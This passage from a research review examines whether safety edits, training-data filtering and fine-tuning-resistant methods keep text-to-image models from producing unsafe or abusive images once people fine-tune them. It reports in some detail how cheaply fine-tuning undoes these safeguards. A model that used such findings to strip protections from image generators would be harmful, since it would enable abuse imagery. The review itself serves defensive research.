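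Full fine-tuning takes far more GPU-hours than training a LoRA, so an edit that survives LoRA training is safe from accidental removal by the kind of fine-tuning most people can afford.

Users get no warning when an edit fails. With all eleven methods, the model's pictures became more realistic during fine-tuning and matched their prompts at least as well as before, so someone checking the results would see an improvement. Applying the original edit again after fine-tuning repairs part of the damage. Alam and colleagues recovered 86% of the earlier safety level this way with RECE, 81% with ESD and 60% with FMN. A well-meaning company could do this routinely if it knew the model had been edited.

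### Why edits fade

The usual explanation is that an edit moves the weights to a point where the model behaves safely, but that many nearby points are still unsafe. Fine-tuning then moves the weights again to fit the new images, and nothing in its loss keeps them away from the unsafe points.

The most direct evidence comes from language models. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) measures how badly a model predicts material it was meant to unlearn as its weights change slightly. The error is high at the edited weights but drops steeply with small changes to them. Methods that make this drop less steep made the unlearning last longer.

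For diffusion models, Suriyakumar and colleagues worked out a simplified case in which the denoising network is a single matrix. Fine-tuning pushes the weights in certain directions, and the edit has emptied certain others. If the two sets overlap, the push into the emptied directions and the resulting change in the weights are at least

$$\text{push}\;\ge\;2\sigma_t\sqrt{\gamma},\qquad \text{change}\;\ge\;\frac{2\sigma_t\sqrt{\gamma}}{\alpha_t^2\lambda_C+\sigma_t^2}$$

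Here $\gamma$ is the overlap, $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the amounts of picture and noise in the training example, and $\lambda_C$ is the greatest variation among the new pictures along the emptied directions. If the new pictures hardly vary there, $\lambda_C$ is small, and a weak push can still move the weights a long way because the training loss opposes the movement only weakly.

Pictures of quite different things share edges, textures and lighting, so some overlap is likely in practice. This would explain why fine-tuning on harmless pictures can bring back a subject that none of them shows. However, a real network is much more complicated than one matrix, and Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for real networks.

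He and colleagues propose a related cause. A single unit in a network often serves several unrelated purposes, so units that help draw anime may also hold traces of the erased material, and strengthening them for the new style could bring that material back. In the example they followed through training, the edit failed just as the anime style appeared. They did not test the explanation further.

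Other work suggests that unlearning never removed the knowledge. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* finds that many unlearning methods appear to succeed mainly because a network's internal features no longer line up with the final classifier that uses them. *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning* (2026) studies the deletion of individual training pictures. It finds close variants of a deleted picture that the model can still denoise easily, and examines whether they predict the picture's return.

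### Limits of the measurements

Automatic classifiers may make fine-tuned models look safer than they are. Fine-tuning often changes the style of the pictures, and a classifier that works on photographs may fail on drawings. In He and colleagues' experiment, Stable Diffusion's filter blocked none of the pictures generated after full fine-tuning, although people judged eight of them unsafe.

The choice of classifier also matters. Suriyakumar and colleagues measured unsafe content with the Q16 classifier, which Alam and colleagues rejected because of evidence that it is unreliable. Their replacement agreed more closely with people, but it still missed 17% of violent pictures and 8% of pictures of weapons. They checked it on pictures similar to those in the benchmark, so its accuracy on unusual styles is less certain. Tests with harmless subjects avoid much of this difficulty, because people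 can more easily agree on whether a picture contains a golf ball than on whether it is unsafe.

Most of these experiments used versions of Stable Diffusion from 2022. Alam and colleagues repeated part of their benchmark on newer models and got similar results. On everyday photographs, ESD scored 0.684 with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.682 with FLUX, while UCE scored 0.942 and 0.910. FLUX uses a transformer instead of the older U-Net design, so the weakness doesn't depend on one type of network. But they tested only ESD and UCE on FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.

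None of these studies covers FLUX.2, Qwen-Image-2.0 or other recent models. They also test published research methods, not the safety training that companies such as Black Forest Labs apply to their own models. The older results can't show whether that training is more or less durable than ESD, but they are a good reason to test it.

### What erasure does for an unaltered model

Many people never fine-tune the model they download, and for them a good edit removes much of the unsafe output. On a standard set of risky prompts, Wei and colleagues' detector found 560 exposed body parts in pictures from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. After erasure, it found between 98 and 159, depending on which of six methods was used, a reduction of roughly 70% to 80%. The count includes bellies, armpits and feet, so it overstates how many pictures were harmful before and after erasure.

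This protection can make the model worse at following instructions. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, checked whether pictures had the right objects, in the right numbers and colours. The original model scored 76.3, while one edited with AdvUnlearn scored 63.1. Common quality measures mostly miss these errors. A model edited with the researchers' own method, SAGE, scored 75.4, and the edit cut the success rate of attempts to get unsafe pictures from 67.6% to 1.2%. Smaller side effects give users less reason to look for a version without the edit.

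Researchers keep publishing new erasure methods, and many compete on how well their methods withstand cleverly worded prompts. *VisualErase* (2026) criticises earlier defences for concentrating on prompts and text vectors, and instead specifies what the model should draw in place of the erased subject. Wei and colleagues take HOSE's resistance to cleverly worded prompts as a sign that it erases subjects more thoroughly.

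How well an edit resists adversarial prompts is a poor guide to whether it survives fine-tuning. STEREO and AdvUnlearn were both designed to withstand such prompts, yet after full fine-tuning they ranked ninth and tenth of the eleven methods in the SPQR benchmark. Alam and colleagues compared SPQR with four earlier benchmarks and found that none of the four tested harmless fine-tuning. A developer choosing an edit for an open model would learn more from testing it with a few hours of ordinary fine-tuning than with more adversarial prompts.

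## Whether removing images from the training data prevents their return

Editing a trained model to remove an unwanted subject often leaves intact what the model learned about drawing it. Filtering the training data is meant to prevent the model from learning this in the first place, so that anyone who wants to restore the subject has to supply pictures of it.

Filtering images of a subject out of the training data makes that subject harder to generate with an unaltered model, but it has so far done little to make fine-tuning expensive.

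### Why missing pictures matter

*How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) estimated how many training images a text-to-image model needs before it can imitate a face or an artist's style. Across three models, the estimates ranged from 200 to 600, depending on the setup. For a subject as narrow as one person's face, a filter could therefore miss a few pictures and still prevent imitation.

Diffusion models also struggle to generate images outside the range of their training data. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained small models on computer-drawn shapes, so they knew exactly what each training set contained. Models trained on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels could usually draw the sizes in between, and could also draw circles of 24 pixels, but failed at 27 and above. Models trained on pictures of two to seven circles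 got the number right only about half the time when asked for none, one, eight or nine. Adding more training pictures from the same range did not help.

The most encouraging result for filtering comes from language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their two-stage filter took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and they saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or fragments of words) of text like what the filter had removed. That was more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand.

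### Subjects learned separately

If a developer removes every picture of a blue teapot from the training data but leaves pictures of blue bowls and brown teapots, the model still learns the colour from the bowls and the shape from the teapots. It can then probably draw a blue teapot on request.

Sethi and colleagues tested whether models can draw combinations missing from their training data, using four shapes and eight colours, which make 32 combinations. After training on only 11 of them, models drew the right shape in 93% of pictures of the other combinations and the right colour in 94%. With three quarters of the combinations in the training data, they made no mistakes on the rest. Adding new combinations helped more than adding pictures of the same ones, which brought no consistent gain.

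Models combined some abilities badly. When a prompt paired a shape with a number in a new way, they drew the right shape only about 10% of the time, mostly because the objects touched and merged. Photographs are also far more complicated than coloured shapes. But people use image models largely because they can draw things that have never been photographed, and a filter has to overcome that ability.

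Removing CSAM from the training data is necessary, but a model may still generate it by combining what it learned from ordinary pictures of children and from adult sexual content. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend keeping pictures of children out of any training data that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations.

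In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing images of children from the training data would be enough. They chose to filter out children because a filter needs a clear definition, and "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". The paper, accepted for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, also describes a more drastic option. An earlier team removed all pictures of people from a model's training data and afterwards could not get it to draw a person, but few users would want a model with that limitation.

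### Measuring how hard a picture is to get

No one can test every possible prompt, so Creţu and colleagues do not try to prove that a model can never produce a forbidden picture. They ask how long a particular approach takes to succeed. A model is secure against that approach if

$$t_1+t_2\times Q_\alpha\ \ge\ t_{\max}$$

Here $t_1$ is the time to adapt the model, which is zero if the person uses it unaltered, $t_2$ is the time to generate and check one picture, and $Q_\alpha$ is the number of tries that gives a probability $\alpha$ of at least one success. The developer chooses the limit $t_{\max}$, and the paper suggests a long period such as 20 years.

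If each try succeeds with probability $r$, then $Q_\alpha$ is the smallest whole number $n$ for which

$$1-(1-r)^n\ \ge\ \alpha$$

Suppose the potter wants a picture of a teapot with two spouts, and an unaltered model gets it right a quarter of the time. Her chance of at least one good picture is $1-0.75^{10}$, or 94.4%, after ten tries and 95.8% after 11, so she needs 11 tries for at least a 95% chance. At ten seconds per picture, that takes less than two minutes. The same search would take 20 years if the success rate were about one in 21 million.

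Now suppose the model cannot draw teapots, so she first fine-tunes it for an hour. Her eleven tries add only two minutes. For an open model, then, a developer would most need to increase the adaptation time.

Creţu and colleagues therefore propose that adapting an open model should take about as much effort as training one from scratch. Current models fall far short of this: a small LoRA takes about one GPU-hour, while even Photoroom's one-day training run took 768 GPU-hours. Making adaptation harder than that would be of little use, because training a new model is always an alternative. The standard also becomes easier to meet as training from scratch takes less effort, though this doesn't make anyone safer.

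### Filtering with the best available detector

Experiments with CSAM would be illegal and unethical, so Creţu and colleagues used "a child wearing glasses" as a harmless stand-in. They removed images of children from the training data, kept images of glasses, and tested whether the models could still generate a child wearing glasses.

The study used two public collections of captioned web pictures. One has 2.3 million pictures of all kinds with carefully cleaned captions, and the other has 34.3 million that all contain a human face. For each collection, the study compared a model trained on the full data with one trained on the filtered data, keeping everything else the same. All four models used the design of the first Stable Diffusion.

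To find the pictures of children that had to be filtered out, the researchers compared more than 20 automatic methods on hand-labelled pictures. For the general collection, the best method combined a model that examines the picture and caption with a list of words to look for in the caption. It found 93.9% of the pictures with children but also flagged 35% of those without.

The same method did less well on the face collection, where another detector found 92.4%. Running that detector on the whole collection would have cost $23,400 and taken almost 33 years, processing one picture at a time, so the researchers kept the cheaper method. Even that took eight A100s nine days, or 1,728 GPU-hours, which is more than twice the GPU-hours of Photoroom's one-day run, although on slower cards.

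To judge the results, 1,135 people recruited online rated their confidence that a picture showed a child wearing glasses, from −3 to 3. At least three people rated each picture. A rating of 1 or more counted as a success.

| | General collection | Face collection |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures of children found | 93.9% | 87.3% |
| False alarms among other pictures | 35.0% | 18.1% |
| Share of the collection removed | 27.2% | 26.7% |
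| Pictures of children left (estimate) | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| Tries needed with the filtered model | 12 | 9 |
| Extra tries after fine-tuning, compared with the unfiltered model | 1 | 0 |
| Fall in raters' confidence, filtered model | 2.38 points | 2.06 points |
| Fall in raters' confidence, after fine-tuning | 0.90 points | 0.42 points |

Filtering made raters much less confident that the pictures showed the requested subject. But more than a fifth of the pictures still succeeded, so 12 tries were enough to be 95% confident of at least one success. An automated search for better prompts reduced the numbers of tries to 9 and 7.

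The number of pictures the filters missed helps explain this. Even the smaller remainder, 9,800, is many times the 200 to 600 that a model needs to imitate one face or style. A general category such as "child" may need a different number, but a filter would have to be far more accurate to bring the remainder close to that range. The best detector would miss millions of pictures in a collection of two billion.

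Fine-tuning on pictures of the missing subject removed almost all of the remaining difficulty. The fine-tuned model needed one more try than the unfiltered model on the general collection, and no more on the face collection. Filtering also made no significant difference when the researchers taught a model one particular person's face, although only five raters, all from the team, judged that test. The number of tries understates the effect of filtering, because the filtered models' successful pictures looked different from the unfiltered models', and fine-tuning only partly reduced that difference.

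These models were small and produced low-resolution pictures. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to work less well on commercial models, because filters miss more pictures in a larger collection and a better model learns more from them. The lower number of tries on the face collection fits that expectation. But the detector also missed twice the share of children in that collection, so size may not be the reason.

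The stand-in leaves more doubt because glasses are a small, common accessory and the pictures showed clothed people with visible faces. The researchers acknowledge that CSAM is more complex, and it might be harder for a model to combine from separate parts. They also deliberately left the second ingredient in the data. A developer could remove both children and sexual content, so that someone fine-tuning the model would have to supply both, but the study did not test this.

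### A filter that misses nothing

Better detectors might solve the problem of missed pictures, so Creţu and colleagues also asked what a perfect filter would achieve. They needed a subject that had certainly never appeared in a model's training data, and chose Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character that appeared in November 2022, after developers had trained Stable Diffusion 1.4.

The researchers first prompted the model with the name of the character Sprigatito and 20 written descriptions, each five times, and never got a picture of it. They then fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures from a web search and asked for Sprigatito wearing glasses. The character appeared as asked in 87 of 100 images.

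The name might have helped, because "gatito" is Spanish for a small cat, so the researchers scrambled its letters and repeated the test. With a lighter form of fine-tuning, the model learned the character and could place it in a forest, but it couldn't reliably add the glasses. When they trained more of the model, 85 of 100 images matched the prompt, about the same as with the original name.

Only one researcher judged these images, which is weaker evidence than the ratings by 1,135 people. Sprigatito is also an easy subject in some ways. The model's training data included plenty of cats and cartoons, so it only had to learn how this character differs, much as the potter's model only had to learn her glaze. A subject unlike anything in the training data might take more pictures and time.

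In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 9.11 million photographs after filtering out paintings, drawings and other art. A check of 10,000 of the remaining pictures found no paintings, although about 0.7% showed some other kind of art, such as a sculpture or a logo. They also trained the image compressor from scratch and used a text encoder that had learned only from text, so that neither could bring in knowledge of what paintings look like.

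The researchers then trained a LoRA for each of 17 artists on 9 to 50 paintings. People compared the results with pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which had been trained on huge amounts of art and was prompted with only the artist's name. In 76.2% of responses, they judged that the new model matched the style better. This comparison favored the new model, since Stable Diffusion was given no example paintings. When another method gave Stable Diffusion a reference picture, people preferred the new model only 31.5% of the time. Even so, a few dozen pictures taught the model a kind of image that its developers had almost entirely removed from its training data.

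Training the base model took 11,432 hours on A100s. If each LoRA took about an hour, as small ones usually do, adding a style took about a ten-thousandth as much GPU time.

This differs greatly from O'Brien and colleagues' results with text. A cartoon character has one appearance, and 200 pictures show nearly all of it, whereas a field of biology consists of thousands of facts that a model has to learn one by one. That is probably why filtering makes language models more resistant than image models. On the evidence so far, O'Brien and colleagues' models would not have met Creţu and colleagues' standard either. The 300 million tokens of fine-tuning were only about 0.05% of the 550 billion used in the original training.

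### How unsafe pictures affect the output

Creţu and colleagues removed images of one subject from the training data and tested whether the subject returned. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) varied the share of unsafe pictures in the training data and measured how often the finished models produced unsafe output. Friedrich works for Black Forest Labs, which filters its own training data and provided some of the computing for the study.

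The team trained the same model design, Photoroom's 1.2-billion-parameter PRX, on seven collections of mostly synthetic pictures. An automatic classifier labeled the training pictures as safe or unsafe. Each model generated 10,000 pictures, 9,000 of them from prompts meant to produce unsafe content.

| Training pictures | Unsafe share | Unsafe pictures | Unsafe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.94 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
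| 7.94 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 5.0% | 412,000 | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |

More unsafe training data led to more unsafe output, but most of the increase came from the first few percent. Raising the unsafe share of the training data from zero to 5% increased unsafe output by about nine percentage points, and raising it further to 9.6% added less than one. A filter that halves a large unsafe share may therefore achieve little, but removing the last percent or two is worth the effort.

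The share of unsafe pictures in the training data mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe pictures led to 20.6% unsafe output when mixed into 7.94 million pictures and 26.2% in a collection of one million. This makes filtering somewhat more promising for very large collections, because the many unsafe pictures that even an accurate detector misses can still be a small share of the total.

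A model trained on no unsafe pictures still produced unsafe output 16.6% of the time. To check whether their classifier had missed some, Friedrich and colleagues rebuilt the collection using only pictures that four classifiers all labelled safe, and the unsafe share fell only to 13.6%. Training on filtered photographs from the web instead of synthetic pictures raised the share to 23.1%. Replacing the text encoder with one trained to ignore unsafe meanings lowered it to 9.6%. The researchers conclude that the model was building unsafe scenes from safe parts, the same ability that Sethi and colleagues measured with coloured shapes.

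That floor covers nine categories, including weapons, disasters, hate, nudity and sexual content. A model can easily assemble some of these scenes from harmless pictures, such as a burning building from pictures of buildings and fires. Nudity and sexual content depended most strongly on the training data, while hate and self-harm barely did. Filtering should therefore work best on subjects with a specific appearance that a model would have to see to draw.

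Friedrich and colleagues ran the same prompts on 17 open models released from late 2022 to early 2026 and found that unsafe output rose by about six percentage points a year. Self-harm and hate content rose most steeply, while nudity stayed flat, possibly because developers had been filtering mainly for nudity.

Fine-tuning on harmless images weakened the protection here too. The team fine-tuned each model on a small set of attractive photographs that all four classifiers rated safe. Unsafe output from the model trained on the cleanest data rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, the largest increase of any model trained on the full-sized collections. It remained safer than the others, but the gap between it and the model trained on 9.6% unsafe data shrank from 9.8 percentage points to 6.9.

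This probably has a different cause from the failure of edits to finished models. The filter had removed the unsafe pictures before training, so the models had no suppressed knowledge to recover. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made the models more capable and realistic in general, which made them better at drawing whatever the prompt described. If so, any improvement in quality could have a similar effect.

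The models were again small by commercial standards. Each processed about 26 million pictures, less than a quarter as many as Photoroom's one-day run. But tripling the number of parameters hardly changed the results. The classifiers' "unsafe" category also covers much more than illegal content, and the researchers did not test for CSAM or NCII.

### What else a filter removes

Pictures rarely show only one thing. A filter that removes pictures of children also removes the birthday cakes, classrooms and parents in them, so the model learns less about those too.

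Creţu and colleagues looked for such effects in pictures of playgrounds, mothers and women. Filtering made the model trained on the face collection much worse at drawing playgrounds, and raters' confidence that they were looking at one fell by 2.28 points. The model trained on the general collection showed no significant change. This is probably because every picture in the face collection contains a face, and most faces in playgrounds are children's, so the filter removed the playgrounds too. More than half of the pictures in the general collection have no people in them, which left enough empty playgrounds for the model to learn from.

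Mothers became easier to draw, perhaps because fewer pictures of them included anyone else. But on the face collection, requests for "mother" or "woman" more often produced a painting or another stylised picture. The researchers also noticed more head coverings on mothers, though they did not measure this.

A detector with fewer false alarms reduced some of these changes on the face collection but caused new ones on the general collection, where playgrounds became harder to draw.

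The usual quality scores barely reflect this damage. Creţu and colleagues compared filtered and unfiltered models on four sets of test pictures for each of the two collections, and found a significant difference in only two of the eight cases. Friedrich and colleagues report that filtering did not measurably reduce quality, but they relied on the same kind of overall score. They also removed only 1.2% of the pictures, while Creţu and colleagues removed about 27%. A developer who wants to know what a filter has damaged needs to test related subjects one by one.

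### Hosted models and users who alter nothing

Filtering is more useful when a model stays on a company's servers, because users normally cannot fine-tune it, although some companies sell fine-tuning of hosted models. The failed attempts to get Sprigatito from prompts suggest that a complete filter can keep a subject out of a hosted model. An incomplete filter only increases the number of tries a user needs, but each try must also get past the service's checks on prompts and finished pictures, and the company can notice someone who keeps trying. Creţu and colleagues did not test filtering together with such defences.

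Events in 2022 give some support to this combination. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) contrast OpenAI's DALL-E 2 with the first Stable Diffusion. OpenAI filtered sexual content from the training data and kept the model on its servers, and the researchers know of no evidence that anyone used it successfully for NCII on a large scale. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on poorly filtered web data and released it openly, and altered versions became effective tools for NCII. The two releases differed in both openness and filtering, so the comparison cannot show how much filtering contributed.

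Filtering the training data also gives some benefit to people who use an open model without modifying it, though they may never notice. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiment, about 1% of the pictures generated from ordinary prompts counted as unsafe, regardless of the training data. Filtering made a difference only with unsafe prompts, where removing the 1.2% of training pictures that were unsafe reduced unsafe output from 22.8% to 18.3%, or by about a fifth.

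Creţu and colleagues conclude that current methods of filtering children out of training data give hosted models limited protection and open models none. This slightly understates the protection for open models, because someone still has to collect pictures and run the training, which stops people who lack the skill or patience. Kamachee and colleagues argue that such obstacles reduce harm even when they cannot prevent it. Creţu and colleagues are more pessimistic about CSAM, because the people who want it are highly motivated and can share the work of overcoming an obstacle.

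Filtering a new model's training data also does not change models that have already been released. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) reports that filtering is still not universal among developers and that many older, unfiltered models remain easy to get. Switching to one of these models requires no training, though the image quality is lower.

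## Attempts to build models that resist fine-tuning

Most of the edits and filters tested so far were meant only to make a model safe when its developer released it. A smaller group of researchers has looked for weights that stay safe when someone trains them further. The potter could teach such a model her glazes without also undoing its limits, and someone who wanted to undo them would need more pictures, computing power or skill.

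These methods make accidental loss of a safety limit much rarer. They do less against deliberate removal, and an ordinary small fine-tune can still overcome the largest measured increase in resistance.

### How ResAlign rehearses fine-tuning

ResAlign, which Li and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, simulates fine-tuning while it edits the model. Suppose the unwanted subject is golf balls. An ordinary edit reduces the model's ability to draw golf balls while limiting the damage to everything else. ResAlign adds a third term:

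$$\min_\theta\;\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathcal{R}(\theta)+\beta\,\big[\mathcal{L}_h(\theta_{\text{FT}})-\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_h$ is the model's ability to draw golf balls, measured as the negative of its prediction error on pictures of them. $\mathcal{R}$ measures how far its predictions for other prompts have drifted from the original model's. $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ is the model's weights after fine-tuning, so the term in brackets is the ability that fine-tuning restores.

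The developer uses $\beta$ to set how much weight the model's behaviour after future fine-tuning gets relative to its present behaviour. In one test, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.9 cut the share of unsafe pictures after fine-tuning from 18.1% to 6.1%. At exactly 1, where the two terms for the model's present behaviour cancel out, the share rose to 24.1%.

The third term is hard to compute because reducing it requires working out how a change to the current weights would affect the weights after fine-tuning. An exact answer requires going back through every step of the simulated run, and a single A100 ran out of memory after three steps. The shortcut that needs the least computation assumes that any change to the starting weights carries over in full to the fine-tuned weights.

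Li and colleagues use a better approximation, based on the fact that fine-tuning usually doesn't move a good model very far. They treat the fine-tuned weights as the solution to

$$\theta_{\text{FT}}=\arg\min_{\theta'}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{FT}}(\theta')+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the usual prediction error on the new pictures. The second works like a spring that ties the weights to their starting point, and a larger $\gamma$ makes the spring weaker. (Mathematicians call the minimum value of this expression a Moreau envelope.) At the solution, the pull of the new pictures balances the pull of the spring. Differentiating that balance gives

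$$\Big(H+\tfrac{1}{\gamma}I\Big)\,g=\tfrac{1}{\gamma}\,b$$

where $b$ is the gradient of $\mathcal{L}_h$ at the fine-tuned weights, $H$ is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss there, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $g$ is the gradient that the program needs for editing the original weights.

With a single weight and $\gamma=1$, this becomes $g=b/(1+H)$. If the curvature $H$ is zero, changing that weight doesn't affect how well the model fits the new pictures, and the developer's change survives in full. If the curvature is 0.5, two thirds of the change survives. For a whole network, the program approximates the answer with five rounds of a simple calculation that uses only the final weights of the simulated run. Training took 58 minutes this way, compared with 50 minutes using the shortcut that needs the least computation, but it reduced unsafe pictures after fine-tuning from 16% to 7%.

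A developer can't know how people will fine-tune the model, so ResAlign simulates many different fine-tuning runs. For each run, it randomly chooses the pictures, the optimiser, the number and size of the steps, and whether to train the whole network or a LoRA. It then averages the gradients from several runs.

Varying the rehearsal made more difference than adding the third term itself. Without the term, 22.7% of pictures were unsafe after a later fine-tune. Adding it with a fixed rehearsal reduced that only to 18.3%. Varying the rehearsal pictures lowered it to 3.2%, and varying the other conditions to 1.9%.

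### How well ResAlign worked

In the main experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned each edited version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 200 steps on harmless pictures. They then generated images from 931 risky prompts and counted how many a detector flagged as sexual. One set of training pictures showed characters and art styles, and the other contained images made by Stable Diffusion users. The last column gives FID before fine-tuning (lower is better).

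| Method | Unsafe before | After characters and styles | After user-made images | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.0% | – | – | 16.9 |
| SafeGen | 12.0% | 31.5% | 33.4% | 17.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% | 18.3 |
| LCFDSD-NG | 7.9% | 22.4% | 24.7% | 47.2 |
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% | 16.9 |
| RECE | 4.3% | 7.4% | 11.6% | – |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 18.2 |

ResAlign came first in every test. Its rate of unsafe pictures rose about fiftyfold in the worse case but stayed below a fifth of the original model's. RECE, the runner-up, was also among the most durable edits in the SPQR benchmark, which gives some reason to trust the ranking. LCFDSD-NG, an earlier attempt to resist deliberate fine-tuning, badly damaged the model's ordinary pictures.

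The protection lasted for up to 500 fine-tuning steps. It also held with DreamBooth, LoRA and two fine-tuning methods that ResAlign had not simulated during its training, and at most 0.5% of pictures were unsafe. The edited models could still learn new subjects. After DreamBooth training on a specific dog, the likeness score was 0.861, compared with 0.876 for the original model.

Results were similar on SDXL, a larger model from 2023, where 3.3% of pictures were unsafe before fine-tuning and at most 5.9% after it. All of these models use the older U-Net design, so the results may not carry over to a transformer such as FLUX.

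Deliberate removal is harder to resist. When a fifth or more of the fine-tuning pictures were unsafe, most earlier methods became almost as unsafe as the original model, while ResAlign did clearly better. When all the pictures were unsafe, ResAlign's rate of unsafe output reached about 24% in one test. Li and colleagues think perfect resistance may be impossible, because a person can teach a model an erased subject just as they would a new one, and diffusion models learn well from a few examples. Stable Diffusion's success in learning a Pokémon character it had never seen supports this view.

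As a side effect, ResAlign can also make a model produce distorted, mosaic-like images in response to forbidden prompts, and sometimes to harmless prompts that resemble them. Li and colleagues warn that some of the patterns could distress people with a fear of clustered holes. Using ESD's gentler target avoids most of this distortion, but the share of unsafe images then starts at 6.1% and rises to as much as 11.8% after LoRA training.

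### Why flatter might be safer

Li and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the method's success. If fine-tuning moves the weights by a small random amount of typical size $\sigma$, the ability it restores is on average

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_h(\theta_{\text{FT}})-\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)\big]\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{2d}\,\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\nabla^2\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)\big)$$

where $d$ is the number of weights and the trace, $\operatorname{Tr}$, adds up the curvature of $\mathcal{L}_h$ in every direction. An ordinary edit can leave unsafe weights a short, steep step away, whereas ResAlign's third term favours a broad, flat basin, where a small step changes little.

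The argument has two gaps. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the trace is a sum, so steep rises in some directions can cancel out steep falls in others. The formula also assumes that the weights move randomly. This reasonably describes fine-tuning on unrelated pictures, but training on the erased subject pushes the weights in the direction that restores it. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), which mainly concerns language models, finds that the speed of harmful fine-tuning depends on both the curvature of the loss and its steepness near the released weights.

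### GIFT: spoiling the internal picture

In *GIFT*, Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) try to make a chosen subject hard for a model to learn, without simulating any fine-tuning. They alternate between training the model normally on harmless pictures and changing only its cross-attention layers to make it worse at the unwanted subject.

Raising the prediction error on that subject isn't enough, because it may spoil the output while leaving useful information in the layers before it. Information theory gives the reason:

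$$\text{MI}(x;z)\ \ge\ \text{MI}(x;y)$$

Here $x$ is the picture with its caption, $z$ is the network's internal representation of it, $y$ is the output, and MI measures how much information one gives about another. The internal representation contains at least as much information about the picture as the output does, and it can contain more, which a later fine-tune could use. GIFT therefore also pushes the internal representation of the unwanted subject towards random noise with the same average and spread.

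Abdalla and colleagues ran experiments on 26 objects and ten artists' styles. When they fine-tuned a model protected against Van Gogh's style on 20 imitation Van Goghs, it produced no trace of the style for about 600 steps. It then began to reproduce the training pictures, but it couldn't apply the style to a new subject such as a cat. A model edited with ESD had recovered the style by step 100.

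IMMA, an earlier method, blocked the style even more strongly than GIFT but made the model much worse at learning anything else. GIFT gives up some resistance to avoid this. A model protected against learning the toy tortoise could still learn a particular bass guitar.

For each artist, the pictures used to build GIFT's defence and those used to test it came from the same batch, so the test may have been easier than a real attack. GIFT also protects against one subject at a time and needs representative pictures of it, so it suits a named artist better than a broad category such as "unsafe".

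### Patronus: a filter inside the decoder

An open model's safety filter is easy to leave out because it is a separate program. In *PATRONUS*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) build the filter into the image decoder. They train the decoder to turn ordinary grids into images as before but to produce a blank image from an unsafe grid, whatever the prompt. They then make both the decoder and the denoising network more resistant to fine-tuning by repeatedly simulating a short fine-tune and correcting any unsafe behavior it restored.

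The Patronus paper tested its defence by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 200 unsafe pictures and measuring how well the output matched risky prompts. A blank image scores about 15 or 16. Patronus stayed around 17.5 for 500 steps, while ESD reached 32.5 after a single step and SafeGen reached 34.2 within ten.

Li, Pang and colleagues also tested where their own defence fails, which is unusual. It withstood fine-tuning with up to 2,000 pictures and 500 steps, beyond which the model began to produce occasional unsafe images. Earlier defences had failed completely with 200 pictures and fewer than 20 steps, so they describe the improvement as resistance to ten times the data and 25 times the computing.

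Those multiples apply to a very small baseline. Five hundred steps is roughly the length of the potter's glaze run, which costs about 50 cents. The extra data is the bigger obstacle, since 2,000 captioned pictures take much longer to collect than twenty. Full removal would cost more, because the defence was only starting to fail at that point, but the published tests don't show how much more.

### A safeguard that comes off during training

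The simplest design protects the safeguard by taking it out of the way. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Backfires*, store the safety edit as a LoRA of its own. The user removes it, trains a second LoRA on the original model, and then adds both:

$$W=W_0+\Delta W_{\text{safe}}+\Delta W_{\text{new}}$$

A LoRA trained on top of a safeguard may partly learn to reverse it. Subtracting a LoRA trained in the usual way from the original model made unsafe content less common, which suggests that the LoRA had been adding it. FLUX.1-dev showed a harmless version of the same problem. After training on cartoon creatures, the share of pictures with an artist's signature rose from 3% to 25%, although the training pictures had no signatures.

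On Stable Diffusion 1.4, a safety LoRA based on ESD reduced the share of pictures with exposed body parts to 4.5%. Ordinary LoRA training on three sets of cartoon pictures raised the share to 17.1% on average, but it rose only to 6.1% when Kim and colleagues detached the safeguard before training. Van Gogh's style also stayed erased.

Kim and colleagues' method, which they call an intermediate solution, works only if the user puts the safeguard file back. It suits a company that sells fine-tuning as a service, or a business that wants to keep its model safe. Someone who wants to remove the limit can leave the file off at no cost.

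The next table compares how much quality and convenience each design sacrifices. The FID scores come from different test sets, so they are comparable only within a row.

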